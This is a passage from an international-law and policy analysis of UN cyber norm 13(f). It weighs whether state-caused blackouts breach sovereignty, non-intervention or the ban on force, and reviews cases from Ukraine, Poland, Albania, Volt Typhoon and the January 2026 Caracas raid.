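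Governments also define coercion differently. The Council of the EU says coercion could mean compelling a state to take or abandon a course of action against its will. The African Union does not require complete compulsion, and counts threats of intervention as coercion. Australia's definition, in the UN General Assembly's *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021), covers means that deprive, or are intended to deprive, a state of control over inherently sovereign matters.

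Braverman went further than the EU definition, arguing that disruption can be coercive even when nobody can identify a decision the victim was forced into or prevented from taking. Her examples of operations that could be unlawful included cutting power to homes, hospitals, schools, public offices and banks, and stopping power generation. She treated providing the population with a secure energy supply as a sovereign function, so taking control of it away from a government could be coercive.

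On that reading, State B's operation was probably an unlawful intervention, whatever its motive. Britain's position on blackouts is therefore less permissive than its position on sovereignty suggests. But Braverman still required coercion and said that each case depends on its facts, including the operation's scale and effects. Under the British view, a brief local outage with no demand attached could still be lawful, whereas an African government would consider the access alone unlawful.

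### Force and armed attack

Causing a blackout can also breach Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. In *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum*, Schmitt and Pakkam (2024) reviewed official statements and found that every state that has addressed the question judges an operation by its consequences. A growing number of states ask whether its "scale and effects" match those of a conventional use of force.

A cyber operation that causes lasting damage is easy to classify as force. Poland gives permanent and significant damage to a power plant as an example of force. The African Union says that destroying, damaging or permanently disabling critical infrastructure may qualify as force. The United States refers to death, injury or significant destruction. None of these positions clearly covers an operation that shuts down a grid if the grid works again after a restart.

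France can treat a cyber operation as a use of force even if it causes no physical damage. It considers who carried out the operation (including whether they were military), how far they intruded, the effects they intended or achieved, and the kind of target. Norway similarly counts effects that are "physical or otherwise", and Australia includes damage to the functioning of critical infrastructure. The EU's declaration recognises that an operation can severely disrupt daily life without causing physical damage, and says that several operations could together have effects comparable to a conventional use of force.

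The CCDCOE doubts that the outage in State A was a use of force. A lawyer applying the French criteria could argue that it was, because a state intelligence service penetrated an essential system and left many homes without power for days. But the criteria have no set weights, and Schmitt and Pakkam point out that states choose different criteria and add their own.

States have not agreed at the UN on when a cyber operation against a power grid is unlawful. An August 2026 opinion article in The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported that after objections, negotiators cut a sentence from the 2025 report of the UN's Open-ended Working Group that clarified when a cyber operation amounts to force.

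Uncertainty about whether an operation is a use of force often makes no difference under norm 13(f), because a breach of sovereignty or an unlawful intervention is also contrary to a state's obligations under international law. The classification matters more for what a state can do or claim afterwards, because some legal excuses for lesser breaches, including countermeasures, cannot justify force.

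A state that suffers an armed attack may use force in self-defence under Article 51 of the Charter. The International Court of Justice reserved the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, and most states that have addressed the point in the cyber context agree. The United States, however, holds that the right of self-defence potentially applies against any unlawful use of force, a position Schmitt and Pakkam call an outlier.

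It is unclear whether a blackout that causes no deaths or damage can be grave enough to count as an armed attack. Norway says that severely damaging or disabling a state's critical infrastructure may amount to one, and some of the *Tallinn Manual* experts thought severe effects were enough without destruction. The Netherlands notes that states have reached no consensus on such cases.

The CCDCOE thinks the lack of destruction in State A counts strongly against classifying the operation as an armed attack. It also objects to self-defence on practical grounds, because State A learned who was responsible only after it had dealt with the outage, when there was no longer an attack to repel. State A could still ask the UN Security Council to treat the operation as a threat to the peace.

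The article in The National seems to take the opposite view, since it puts shutting down a grid in winter in the same category as armed attacks. It does so because it expects deaths and destruction like those a missile would cause, whereas the case the CCDCOE considers involves neither. The disagreement is mostly about what blackouts do to people. The article is less convincing when it puts the 2015 blackout in Ukraine in the same category, because its own test requires deaths or serious destruction and it identifies neither there.

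### Human rights

People who depend on heating, clean water or medical equipment can die in a long blackout, so the right to life is an obvious basis for a complaint, but it is unclear whether the attacking state's duty to respect that right extends to people in another country.

Australia says in its statement in the UN General Assembly compendium that states owe human rights obligations to individuals under their jurisdiction. People in a foreign city are ordinarily under their own government's jurisdiction, and it is hard to see how losing their electricity would place them under another state's.

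The EU's declaration gives a victim a slightly stronger argument. It limits a state's duty to protect human rights to people within its jurisdiction, but does not put that limit on the duty not to violate rights. A lawyer could argue that the second duty therefore applies to people anywhere. But the declaration also says that states have the same human rights obligations online as offline, so the EU probably did not mean to remove whatever limits already applied.

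The African Union says states should ensure their conduct does not infringe the rights of people in other countries. This is the most helpful language for victims of a blackout caused by another state, but the African Union presents it as a requirement of "responsible behavior", and the examples that follow concern surveillance and the misuse of data. The EU's list of rights particularly at risk online includes privacy and freedom of expression but not the right to life.

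A human rights claim over blackout deaths is arguable but uncertain. It would seldom decide whether an operation broke international law, because an outage that killed people would probably breach another rule anyway.

### Three blackouts compared

The table gives the probable legal result, by severity of outage, when one state cuts the power in another in peacetime, nobody disputes who did it, and the attacker has no legal excuse.

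| Rule | Ten minutes, no damage | Several days, with deaths in hospitals | Lasting damage to grid equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Disputed | Breach, except on the British view | Breach, except on the British view |
| Non-intervention | Only if coercive | Probable breach on the British view; otherwise depends on purpose | Probable breach on the British view if it cuts supply; otherwise depends on purpose |
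| Use of force | No | Probably | Yes, if the damage is significant |
| Armed attack | No | Uncertain; more likely as deaths rise | Probably only if the damage is extensive |
| Human rights | Unlikely breach | Arguable | Arguable if people are harmed |

The ten-minute outage is the hardest case for the norm. It impairs a public service, and 13(f) sets no minimum length, so whether it violates the norm depends on whether the operation was lawful. An African government would call it unlawful because the access was unauthorised. A German or American lawyer might say the effects were too slight to make it unlawful, while a British lawyer would ask whether it was coercive. These countries have all endorsed the norm, but they could disagree about whether this operation violated it.

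Even a ten-minute outage can be coercive if it serves as a warning, for example if the attacker tells the government that the next blackout will last a week unless it changes its foreign policy. The African Union counts threats of intervention as coercion, and other governments would probably also see the short outage as part of an attempt to compel.

In the hospital case, the attacker would argue that it only cut off electricity, and that the failure of backup generators killed the patients. That defence is weak under Australia's test, which covers indirect consequences that the attacker intended or could reasonably expect. The Council of the EU also counts indirect deaths when assessing an armed attack. The American test, whether the operation "proximately" caused death, leaves more room for argument. An attacker might plausibly expect generators to last through the first night, but by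 the third day, with hospitals reporting that they were running out of fuel, it could hardly claim that the failures were unexpected.

For these reasons, the operation was probably a use of force. There would be very little doubt that it was also an armed attack if it killed hundreds of people, but real doubt if it killed only a few. The published positions don't specify how many deaths make a use of force an armed attack.

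Significant damage to equipment is more clearly a use of force, even if nobody dies. Most states would probably not consider it an armed attack if an operation ruined a single transformer that engineers replaced within a week. The case for calling it an armed attack would be much stronger if the operation destroyed enough equipment to leave a region without reliable power for months. The United States would not need to distinguish between the two cases, but it would still require any forcible response to be necessary and proportionate.

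### What does the norm add?

Every result in the table would be the same without norm 13(f). This is the strongest form of Grigsby's 2015 objection that the norm is redundant.

The objection is correct about what the norm prohibits, because of the lawfulness qualifier and paragraph 10. Australia describes the eleven norms as guidance "additional to international law". That description fits the norm on reporting software vulnerabilities, which goes beyond what general international law clearly requires, but not 13(f), which has no content without the obligations it refers to.

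But norms can do more than prohibit. Many countries make assaulting a police officer a separate offence, although assault is already a crime, to give officers special protection. Norm 13(f) could similarly single out unlawful attacks on infrastructure for condemnation. Its wording supports this reading, since it names a class of targets and describes the harm to them in some detail.

Assaulting a police officer usually carries a heavier sentence than other assaults, but 13(f) attaches no consequence to an unlawful attack on a grid and contains no statement that it is worse than an unlawful attack on a shoe factory. Readers have to infer the extra condemnation from the experts' decision to write a separate norm. That inference is reasonable but of little practical use to governments. A government that accuses another of violating the norm must also be prepared to say that the operation was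 unlawful, and a careful legal adviser will want to know which obligation the operation breached. If the British government invoked 13(f) over a ten-minute outage, it could end up relying on the sovereignty rule it rejects.

A more ambitious reading is that the norm shapes expectations where the law is disputed. The text gives this reading some support, because the impairment clause would have no purpose if operations that interrupt a service without causing damage were always lawful. States that endorsed the norm have therefore accepted, at least by implication, that some blackouts without damage are unlawful. After an outage like the one in State A, that would be a good answer to the claim that only physical destruction is unlawful.

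The implication is too general to establish which blackouts are unlawful or which rule they breach. The clause would still have a purpose even if it covered only plainly coercive outages. The stronger claim that the norm makes a doubtful operation unlawful, or creates a presumption against it, conflicts with paragraph 10.

The law could still move closer to the norm. Schmitt and Pakkam note that a consensus among states over time can produce a binding interpretation of an existing rule. Braverman contributed to such a consensus by listing power cuts as possible interventions, as did the African Union by listing disabled infrastructure as a possible use of force. Gronke and Steinbrecher report that some governments, including Brazil and the Philippines, also think discussing existing law could lead to new rules. But governments could have published all of these positions without norm 13(f),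 so it is hard to tell how much the norm has contributed.

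## Have states kept to the norm, and what happened when they did not?

On 23 December 2015 a cyber operation cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in western Ukraine. Ukraine blamed Russia, which had helped to write the norm six months earlier. The General Assembly adopted resolution 70/237, which endorsed the 2015 report, on the same day as the blackout. The timing was almost certainly a coincidence, because such operations take months to prepare.

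### The Ukrainian blackouts

The 2015 operation hit three regional electricity companies. SecurityWeek reported multiple blackouts in the Ivano-Frankivsk region, and Security Affairs' *Russia-linked Sandworm APT implicated in major cyber attack on Poland’s power grid* calls the event the first blackout caused by malicious software. Engineers restored power within one to six hours, according to figures the British government later published.

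A year later, shortly before midnight on 17 December 2016, an operation against a transmission substation cut off about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for roughly an hour. Joe Slowik, then an analyst at the industrial security company Dragos, argued in 2019 that the attackers had tried and failed to cause lasting physical damage.

Within five days of the first blackout, Ukraine's security service blamed Russia. The security company iSIGHT Partners soon linked the blackout to Sandworm, a hacking group that Western governments identify as unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Other governments waited more than four years. In February 2020, Britain publicly blamed the GRU for both blackouts. The EU sanctioned the unit that July, and the United States announced charges against six of its officers in October. Russia has denied responsibility throughout.

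Private researchers had pointed to the same group almost from the start, so uncertainty about the culprit can't fully explain the delay. Governments also had to decide whether an accusation was worth making. Britain finally accused the GRU in a statement about a different operation, against Georgia, which listed the blackouts among the GRU's past operations.

None of these measures relied on norm 13(f). The American charges were for crimes under American law, such as computer fraud, and the EU acted under its own sanctions rules, which cover cyber attacks with a significant effect.

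It is also doubtful that the blackouts happened in peacetime. Russia had occupied Crimea since 2014 and was backing armed groups in eastern Ukraine, and in November 2016 the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court described the situation in Crimea as an international armed conflict. If the law of armed conflict applied, the operations were lawful only against military targets. Nobody has shown that cutting power to households far from the front gave Russia a military advantage. The blackouts therefore look like breaches of the norm whether or not the two countries were at war, but they are poor evidence of how states behave in peacetime. The same is true of attacks on Ukraine's grid after the full-scale invasion of 2022.

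### Poland, December 2025

Poland was at peace when attackers struck its energy sector on 29 December 2025. CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, compared the attacks to arson in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. It reported attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat-and-power plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. The farms lost contact with the grid companies but kept generating electricity. At the heat-and-power plant, security software blocked an attempt to destroy data on its computers.

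CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes an attack on another, smaller plant, which heats the homes of 50,000 people. The public did not hear about this attack until August 2026. The attack stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system, which halted the combined production of electricity and heat. The outage was short, and customers kept their heating.

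The plant's operators had blamed the shutdown on a contractor's error and reported it only for information, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. Investigators needed more than three months to work out what had happened.

The attacks fit the wording of norm 13(f) even though no customer lost power. The attackers damaged infrastructure that serves the public by disabling control equipment at the farms, and they briefly impaired the smaller plant's operation. Most governments that have taken a position would treat such damage on another state's territory as a violation of sovereignty. If a state was responsible, it probably breached the norm.

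Officials disagreed about how close Poland had come to a blackout. Antoniuk's *Poland says it repelled major cyberattack on power grid, blames Russia* quotes the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, as saying that it was "very close". Prime Minister Donald Tusk said on 15 January that critical infrastructure, meaning the transmission network and whatever else keeps the whole system safe, had never been under threat, according to the Polish government's *Poland Stops Cyberattacks on Energy Infrastructure* (2026). CERT Polska's analysis is closer to Tusk's view, since it found that losing all 30 farms at once would not have destabilised the grid.

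The British government later said that 500,000 people could have lost electricity. CERT Polska gives almost the same number for the larger plant's heating customers, so the British government may have confused heating customers with electricity customers.

Tusk's statement that critical infrastructure was never threatened could have made it awkward for Poland to accuse another government of attacking it. But Poland can still designate wind farms and heating plants as critical, whatever Tusk meant by the term.

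### The FSB or the GRU?

Tusk also said that everything pointed to groups directly linked to the Russian services, without saying which service. Security companies soon named specific groups. ESET (2026), a Slovak company, attributed the attack to Sandworm with medium confidence because the destructive software resembled Sandworm's earlier work. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* blamed ELECTRUM with moderate confidence, using the company's name for the group that Dragos' *ELECTRUM* holds responsible for both Ukrainian blackouts.

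CERT Polska reached a different conclusion at the end of January. It found that the attackers' servers and network devices overlapped heavily with those used in earlier campaigns by a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear. Western governments link that group to Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. CERT Polska found the resemblance to Sandworm's software too general to prove anything, and said it could not determine whether Sandworm had taken part.

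ESET stood by its finding but conceded that different groups might have carried out other parts of the operation, according to a Reuters report in GDN Online. If so, that would reconcile the two accounts, though the FSB group had no public record of destroying anything. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, said that if the group was responsible, it had escalated from long-term espionage to causing damage.

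On 13 July 2026, 196 days after the attack, Britain and the EU blamed it on the FSB's Centre 16. Neither explained in its announcement why it blamed the FSB rather than the GRU. CERT Polska did not attribute the attack on the smaller plant to anyone, even in its August report.

Competent investigators named two different Russian agencies, with some evidence for each. The dispute does not change Russia's legal responsibility, because a state answers for all its intelligence services, but it affects how convincing the accusation is to governments that have no intelligence of their own.

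### The response to the attack on Poland

The EU announced sanctions on nine people and four entities (EEAS, *Cyber / Russia*) and called the package its largest in response to cyber operations (EEAS, *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem*, 2026). Britain listed 24 people and entities (UK government, *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*). Germany summoned the Russian ambassador (WSLS, *EU targets Russian intelligence officers*, 2026), and France planned to do the same (Euronews, *Paris to summon Russia envoy over vast cyber campaign*, 2026).

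It is hard to tell whether anyone was punished for the attack on Poland in particular. WSLS reported that the EU's sanctions, mostly asset freezes and travel bans, focused on Centre 16. The EU's own statement says its list includes GRU officers, criminals, self-described hacktivists and private companies. In its announcement, Britain blames the FSB for the attack but cites GRU operations, password theft and pro-Kremlin propaganda as the reasons for its sanctions.

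The accusers mentioned norms in general terms or not at all. The EU said that all states, including Russia, should adhere to the UN framework and its norms. NATO (2026) said that Russia's activities disregarded agreed norms of responsible behaviour. The *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) by the government of Poland, the victim, was the most explicit, describing the sanctions as a reaction to actions that violated international law and established norms. None of the three identified norm 13(f) or said which rule of international law Russia had broken. The British announcement called the attack reckless and irresponsible but mentioned neither norms nor international law.

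Britain's silence fits its view of sovereignty, which would have obliged it to show coercion or force before accusing Russia of breaching 13(f). (It may equally be that press officers don't think about paragraph numbers.)

Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov rejected the accusations and said Russia had never heard any evidence for them, according to AFP's *Russia slams 'baseless' EU accusations of cyber attacks* (2026). He also called the sanctions illegal and said Russia had learned to get round them. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* reports that President Vladimir Putin had dismissed similar European allegations a month earlier as a pretext for "aggressive plans" against Russia.

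Peskov's complaint about evidence is partly fair. CERT Polska had published a detailed account of the attack and its reasons for suspecting one group, but linking that group to an office in the FSB depends largely on government assessments that outsiders cannot check.

### Volt Typhoon and other hidden access

China's alleged conduct is different because nobody has lost electricity. In May 2023 Microsoft and the governments of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand disclosed intrusions by a group Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon and attributed them to the Chinese state. The targets included organisations in Guam, where the United States has major military bases.

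In February 2024, American agencies and their partners went further, saying that the group was preparing to disrupt American infrastructure in a major crisis or conflict. They said it had entered communications, energy, transport and water networks, and in some cases had kept its access for at least five years. They reasoned that many of the targets had little value for ordinary espionage. This is evidence of the group's purpose, but the conclusion is still an inference, and outsiders have seen only part of the material behind it.

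China denied the accusation. Its national virus response centre published reports in 2024 claiming that American agencies had invented the campaign and that the activity resembled that of a criminal group. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had come close to admitting to the campaign at a private meeting in Geneva the previous December. According to the newspaper, the remarks were indirect and somewhat ambiguous, but the Americans present took them as a warning about Taiwan.

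The United States disrupted a network of hijacked devices that Volt Typhoon had used, but announced no indictments or sanctions specifically for the group in the two years after the disclosure. The February 2024 warning did not cite norm 13(f), which would have been hard to invoke because it does not cover access alone.

It might also have invited questions about American practice. The New York Times reported in June 2019 that the United States had placed potentially disruptive code in Russia's power grid, partly as a warning. President Donald Trump called the story untrue, and the Kremlin said that, if true, it pointed to the possibility of cyber warfare. The alleged conduct is much the same as China's, but the public case is weaker because the newspaper relied on unnamed current and former officials and Russia published no technical evidence.

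Russia has a similar record in the other direction. In March 2022 the United States unsealed charges against three officers of the FSB's Centre 16 over intrusions into energy companies between 2012 and 2017. Russia denied such activity, and nobody reported a blackout. If the attack on Poland is correctly attributed to Centre 16, it weakens the case that long-held access is harmless.

In April 2025, Chinese police in Harbin accused three named people of attacking energy, transport, water and communications infrastructure in Heilongjiang province, and said they worked for the US National Security Agency. American officials have not confirmed this, and the police published too little for outsiders to check the claim.

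### Iran, Israel and the United States

The clearest use of norm 13(f) in a public accusation concerned a cyber attack on Albania. On 15 July 2022 the attack forced the Albanian government to shut down online public services. On 7 September Albania blamed Iran, cut diplomatic relations and ordered Iran's diplomats to leave within 24 hours.

The White House supported Albania the same day. It said that Iran had disregarded a peacetime norm against damaging critical infrastructure that serves the public, and that Albania regarded the affected networks as critical. It did not cite the paragraph number, but it was clearly referring to the UN norm. It also left out the lawfulness qualifier, which made its wording close to the unconditional text that the United States had proposed in 2015.

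Iran called the accusation baseless. Two days later, the United States sanctioned Iran's intelligence ministry and its minister. Almost immediately, Albania reported another attack, this time on a border-control system, and again blamed Iran. Invoking the norm and expelling the diplomats had not stopped the attacks.

Iran and Israel have also accused each other, usually through the press. In April 2020 an operation targeted Israeli water facilities but caused little disruption. Unnamed officials blamed Iran, whose UN mission replied that Iran did not engage in cyber warfare. On 9 May computers failed at Iran's Shahid Rajaee port, and ships and lorries backed up for days. The Washington Post cited officials who described the failure as Israeli retaliation. Israel did not confirm involvement.

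In October 2021 a cyber operation disabled the payment system at petrol stations across Iran, leaving drivers queuing for fuel. An Iranian official blamed the United States and Israel within days, and The New York Times later cited two American defence officials who said Israel was responsible. A group that presented itself as independent hackers claimed a similar attack in December 2023. Israel has neither admitted nor clearly denied a role. If the officials were right, Israel impaired a service used by millions of people and would need a legal justification, which it has never offered publicly.

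Neither government appears to have relied on norm 13(f) in these exchanges. Neither had a member in the 2021 group of experts, although Israel had one in the 2015 group, and both have reason to avoid arguing publicly about their own operations. The victim of the water attack may have thought retaliation more useful than a complaint.

Iranian operations have also affected countries that had no part in the dispute. In late 2023, a group that the United States links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards attacked Israeli-made equipment at water utilities. One utility in Pennsylvania switched to manual operation, and about 180 homes in the west of Ireland lost water for two days. The United States sanctioned six Iranian officials in February 2024 under its counter-terrorism powers.

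Some accusations are poorly supported. After a blackout that began on 7 March 2019 and left most of Venezuela without power for days, President Nicolás Maduro blamed an American cyber attack. The United States denied it, Venezuela produced no technical evidence, and engineers pointed to years of neglected maintenance. There is a stronger case that a cyber attack caused the Caracas blackout of January 2026, which happened during an American military operation.

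### What accusations lead to

| Case | Effect on the public | Time until a formal accusation | Did the accusers cite the norm? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | About 230,000 people without power for 1–6 hours | Ukraine: 5 days; Britain: over 4 years | No | EU sanctions and US charges in 2020 |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | A fifth of Kyiv's supply lost for about an hour | Britain: over 3 years | No | Same measures as for 2015 |
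| Iranian petrol stations, October 2021 | Fuel queues across the country | Iran: days | Apparently not | No public penalty |
| Albania, July 2022 | Online public services shut down | 54 days | Yes, the United States paraphrased it | Expulsions and US sanctions |
| Volt Typhoon, disclosed May 2023 | None known | Same day as the disclosure | Not in the main warnings | Disruption of a network the group used |
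| Poland, December 2025 | One brief plant outage; no customers cut off | EU and Britain: 196 days | Only UN norms in general | Sanctions; ambassador summoned |

Western governments have become faster at accusing Russia of attacks on power systems. They once took more than four years, but took about six and a half months after the attack on Poland. Poland's membership of the EU and NATO probably explains the change, together with the deterioration of relations with Russia since 2022. The severity of the harm does not, because the Polish attack did far less damage than the earlier one. The EU blamed Russia 75 days after the February 2022 attack on the Viasat satellite network, which also cut remote connections to thousands of German wind turbines.

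Dan Efrony and Yuval Shany's *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (2018) examined eleven cyber operations to see whether states followed the rules in the *Tallinn Manual*. It found that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept those rules, and that their interest in making the law more certain was uneven. Victim states often preferred silence or ambiguity, which left them free to choose their response. The study covered legal rules rather than the UN norms, but the later cases look similar. Even Poland, which said international law had been violated, did not say which obligation Russia had broken, so it did not make a complete case that Russia had breached norm 13(f).

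Martha Finnemore and Duncan Hollis are more hopeful in *Beyond Naming and Shaming* (2020). They argue that accusations can help build norms even if the accused government doesn't change its behavior, because other governments learn what their peers are willing to condemn. The Albanian case gives this argument some support, since the United States applied the norm to government websites, which many people would not have considered critical infrastructure. But one clear citation in more than ten years would be slow progress toward establishing a norm.

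### Does the norm restrain anyone?

Judging whether the norm has restrained states requires comparing what they did with what they would have done without it. A list of breaches is not enough, because states break effective rules too. Comparing the years before and after 2015 does not support the norm's defenders, since the first publicly known blackout caused by a cyber operation came six months after the experts agreed on the text. But cyber capabilities were also growing, so the norm might have prevented something worse.

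The norm's defenders can point out that blackouts caused by state cyber operations are very rare. Before 2026, the only well-documented cases were in Ukraine, during its conflict with Russia. Several governments apparently have access to other countries' infrastructure but have not used it to turn off the power. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre handled more than 200 incidents related to critical infrastructure in the year to May 2026 and believed hostile states were behind about 75% of them, according to Holyrood's *UK sanctions destructive Russian cyber hackers targeting critical services* (2026). The British public would surely have noticed if those states had been trying to cause blackouts.

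The true number of outages may be somewhat higher than the number publicly recorded. The operators of the smaller Polish plant mistook sabotage for a contractor's error, and operators elsewhere may have made the same mistake without anyone checking. But investigators would look closely at a blackout in a large city, so any missed outages would mostly be small.

Disruptive cyber operations are difficult to carry out, which explains part of the pattern. In *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), Lennart Maschmeyer uses Russian operations in Ukraine to argue that attackers have to trade off speed, intensity and control, so their operations often achieve less than planners want. The Kyiv blackout lasted an hour, and in Poland the attackers reached about 30 energy sites without cutting off any households. This difficulty is a good explanation for why blackouts have been short, but a weaker one for why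 there have been so few, because Russia showed in 2015 that a determined state could black out part of a region for a few hours.

Fear of retaliation could explain Russia's choice of victims. Russia caused blackouts in Ukraine, which has no mutual defence treaty with the United States, but for ten years caused no publicly known blackout in a NATO country. Norm 13(f) protects Ukraine and NATO countries equally, so it cannot explain the difference. The attack on Poland weakens the retaliation explanation, since whoever ordered it was willing to risk a confrontation with NATO. Perhaps they expected to escape blame or to face nothing worse than sanctions. The UK government's *UK sanctions Russian spies at the heart of Putin’s malicious regime* announced sanctions on three GRU units and 18 officers in July 2025, five months before the attack on Poland.

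The simplest explanation is that states rarely have much to gain from attacking critical infrastructure in peacetime. A blackout angers the victim and reveals access that would be more useful in a war. If the American account of Volt Typhoon is right, China has been saving its access for a crisis. This also explains why the confirmed blackouts happened in Ukraine, where Russia was already in a conflict.

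Motive can't explain everything either. If the reports are accurate, Iran and Israel evidently saw some benefit in disrupting each other's civilian services before they were openly at war, and they mostly chose water, fuel and ports. Both may have avoided blackouts because they considered them too serious, but that caution could have come from concern about civilians or fear of escalation rather than from the UN norm.

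Governments had such concerns before the norm existed. The New York Times reported in 2009 that American officials had planned a cyberattack to freeze Iraqi bank accounts before the 2003 invasion, but dropped the idea because they feared the damage would spread through the world's financial system.

Denials are better evidence that the norm has some influence. Russia, China and Iran deny disrupting foreign infrastructure in peacetime rather than claim a right to do so, which suggests that an admission would harm them. But they also deny spying, which none of the 2015 UN norms prohibits in general, and admitting to disruption could expose them to legal claims and sanctions even without norm 13(f).

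There is no public case of officials giving up a useful and feasible operation because of the norm, which is the evidence needed to show that the norm itself restrains governments. The records would be secret, so the lack of a public case is only weak evidence against the norm. A government that seriously carries out the review the 2021 experts asked for may well have refused some proposals. Britain's National Cyber Force, for example, said in 2023 that its operations had to be accountable, precise and calibrated, but its lawyers would have to ask about civilian harm under British and international law even without the norm.

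On this evidence, the norm has at most a small effect on whether states attack infrastructure, and self-interest explains most of their restraint. It has more visibly affected what accusers can say afterwards, mainly in the Albanian case. Even there, Albania had to impose the penalty itself, with help from an ally willing to impose sanctions.

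## What does the Caracas blackout of January 2026 show?

Early on 3 January 2026, American forces attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, Cilia Flores. Parts of the city lost power during the raid, which the US government named Operation Absolute Resolve and described as law enforcement. The blackout may be the closest real case to a state cutting off electricity to enforce a rule on another state's territory. But it is hard to use as a test of norm 13(f), because nobody outside the US government knows how much of it a cyber operation caused.

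### What caused the blackout?

The idea that a cyber operation caused the blackout began with President Donald Trump, who told reporters that most of the city's lights had gone out because of "a certain expertise" on the American side. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Cyber Command, Space Command and other agencies had layered different effects to clear a path for the raid. Neither man said outright that hackers had cut the power, and Trump later credited what he called a "discombobulator", according to CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan*.

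Unnamed officials told The New York Times that hackers working for the United States had switched off the power in Caracas and could restore it within minutes, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*. They also said cyber operations had disrupted air defence radar. Most residents noticed little, but some neighbourhoods near the base where Maduro was staying had no electricity for up to 36 hours. SC Media's *Cyber strikes during Maduro’s capture substantiated*, which summarises the same report, gives three days. Former officials and security experts quoted in Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) also thought the outage looked like a military cyber operation.

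The evidence of physical damage is much easier to check. On 4 January the state electricity company, Corpoelec, said that the attack had severely damaged the Panamericana and Escuela Militar substations and put four transmission lines out of service. Airwars (2026), a group that monitors civilian harm in conflicts, published the statement with the exact locations of both sites. Images that CyberScoop reviewed show apparent bullet holes, wrecked equipment and oil leaks at the two substations, and video shows a third damaged substation at Fuerte Tiuna, a military installation. The grid and military experts CyberScoop interviewed agreed that this damage alone could have caused the outages.

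Both accounts could be true. A cyber operation might have briefly cut power over a wide area, while gunfire and bombs caused the longer outages near the targets. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, told CyberScoop that the planners had probably combined the two. But Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer now working in Spain, said that her team in the country had seen no widespread blackout. She said that very few areas had outages of only a few minutes, and that the areas that lost power were without it for a couple of hours. People can easily miss a short outage in the middle of the night, but they are less likely to miss one during an air raid.

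Some experts suspected that graphite bombs, which short-circuit electrical equipment, caused the blackout. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, adds that Venezuela's grid had been failing for years, which makes it hard to tell an outage caused by a cyber operation from an ordinary breakdown.

| Explanation | Main support | Could norm 13(f) apply? |
|---|---|---|
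| Cyber operation alone | Unnamed officials; Trump's hint | Yes |
| Gunfire, bombs or missiles | Images of three substations; Venezuelan statements | No |
| Graphite bombs | Suggestions by outside experts | No |
| Cyber operation followed by strikes | Compatible with the officials' account and the images | Only to the cyber part |

A cyber operation plausibly contributed to the blackout, but this has not been established. The officials may well have known what happened, but they offered no technical evidence that outsiders could examine, and neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had confirmed a cyber cause when CyberScoop published its review. Physical damage better explains the outages that lasted hours or days.

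### How Washington justified the raid

Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council on 5 January that the raid was "a law enforcement operation in furtherance of lawful indictments", according to Just Security's *U.S. Allies and Adversaries’ Reactions to Operation Absolute Resolve to Capture Maduro*. He said there was no war against Venezuela and called Maduro an illegitimate president. He also cited the American arrest of Panama's former leader Manuel Noriega in 1989, according to a United Nations summary.

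An American indictment gives American officers no authority in Caracas. South Africa's representative said at the same meeting that a state violates another's sovereignty if it makes an arrest there without consent. Maduro's disputed election does not change this, because somebody entitled to speak for Venezuela would still have had to agree to the raid.

The fullest official reasoning is in a memorandum of 23 December 2025 from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice binds the executive branch. The department released a heavily redacted version on 13 January. In it, the office mainly considers whether the president needed permission from Congress, and argues that he did not because the operation would fall short of "war" in the constitutional sense.

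*This OLC Opinion Is 'Bullshit'* (Maurer, 2026) quotes the Office of Legal Counsel's admission that it had "not reached a definitive conclusion about how international law would apply". *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela* (Pompilio, 2026) therefore seems too generous in summarising the opinion as finding the operation consistent with both domestic and international law.

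The memorandum also makes the usual justifications harder to use. Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers*, a critical analysis, identifies the memorandum's most important concession as its acknowledgement that the operation would be a use of force. The memorandum's lawyers identified no armed attack on the United States, actual or imminent, and wrote that military commanders had not described Maduro's actions as a direct or imminent threat to American forces. That leaves little basis for claiming self-defence, and the Security Council had not authorised force.

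Officials publicly alluded to self-defence, an invitation, humanitarian aims and weapons of mass destruction. But according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump OLC’s Punt on the Global Legal Case for Venezuela Matters*, the administration did not state authoritatively whether it relied on any of them. On the public evidence, the raid very probably violated the UN Charter's prohibition on the use of force.

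### Did the blackout breach the norm?

If a cyber operation caused at least some of the outage, it disrupted a grid that served the public. Corpoelec's list of areas without power, reproduced by Airwars, consists largely of residential districts. The Panamericana substation supplied the Escuela Militar ("military school") circuit, but also Caricuao, Coche and other parts of the city. The substation at Fuerte Tiuna may have served mainly the armed forces, so it would be harder to say whether the norm covered an operation that cut power only there.

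The lawfulness qualifier is also easier to satisfy here than it would be for an isolated ten-minute outage. If the raid was an unlawful use of force, a cyber operation that helped carry it out was part of the same violation, even if a few minutes without electricity would not amount to force on their own.

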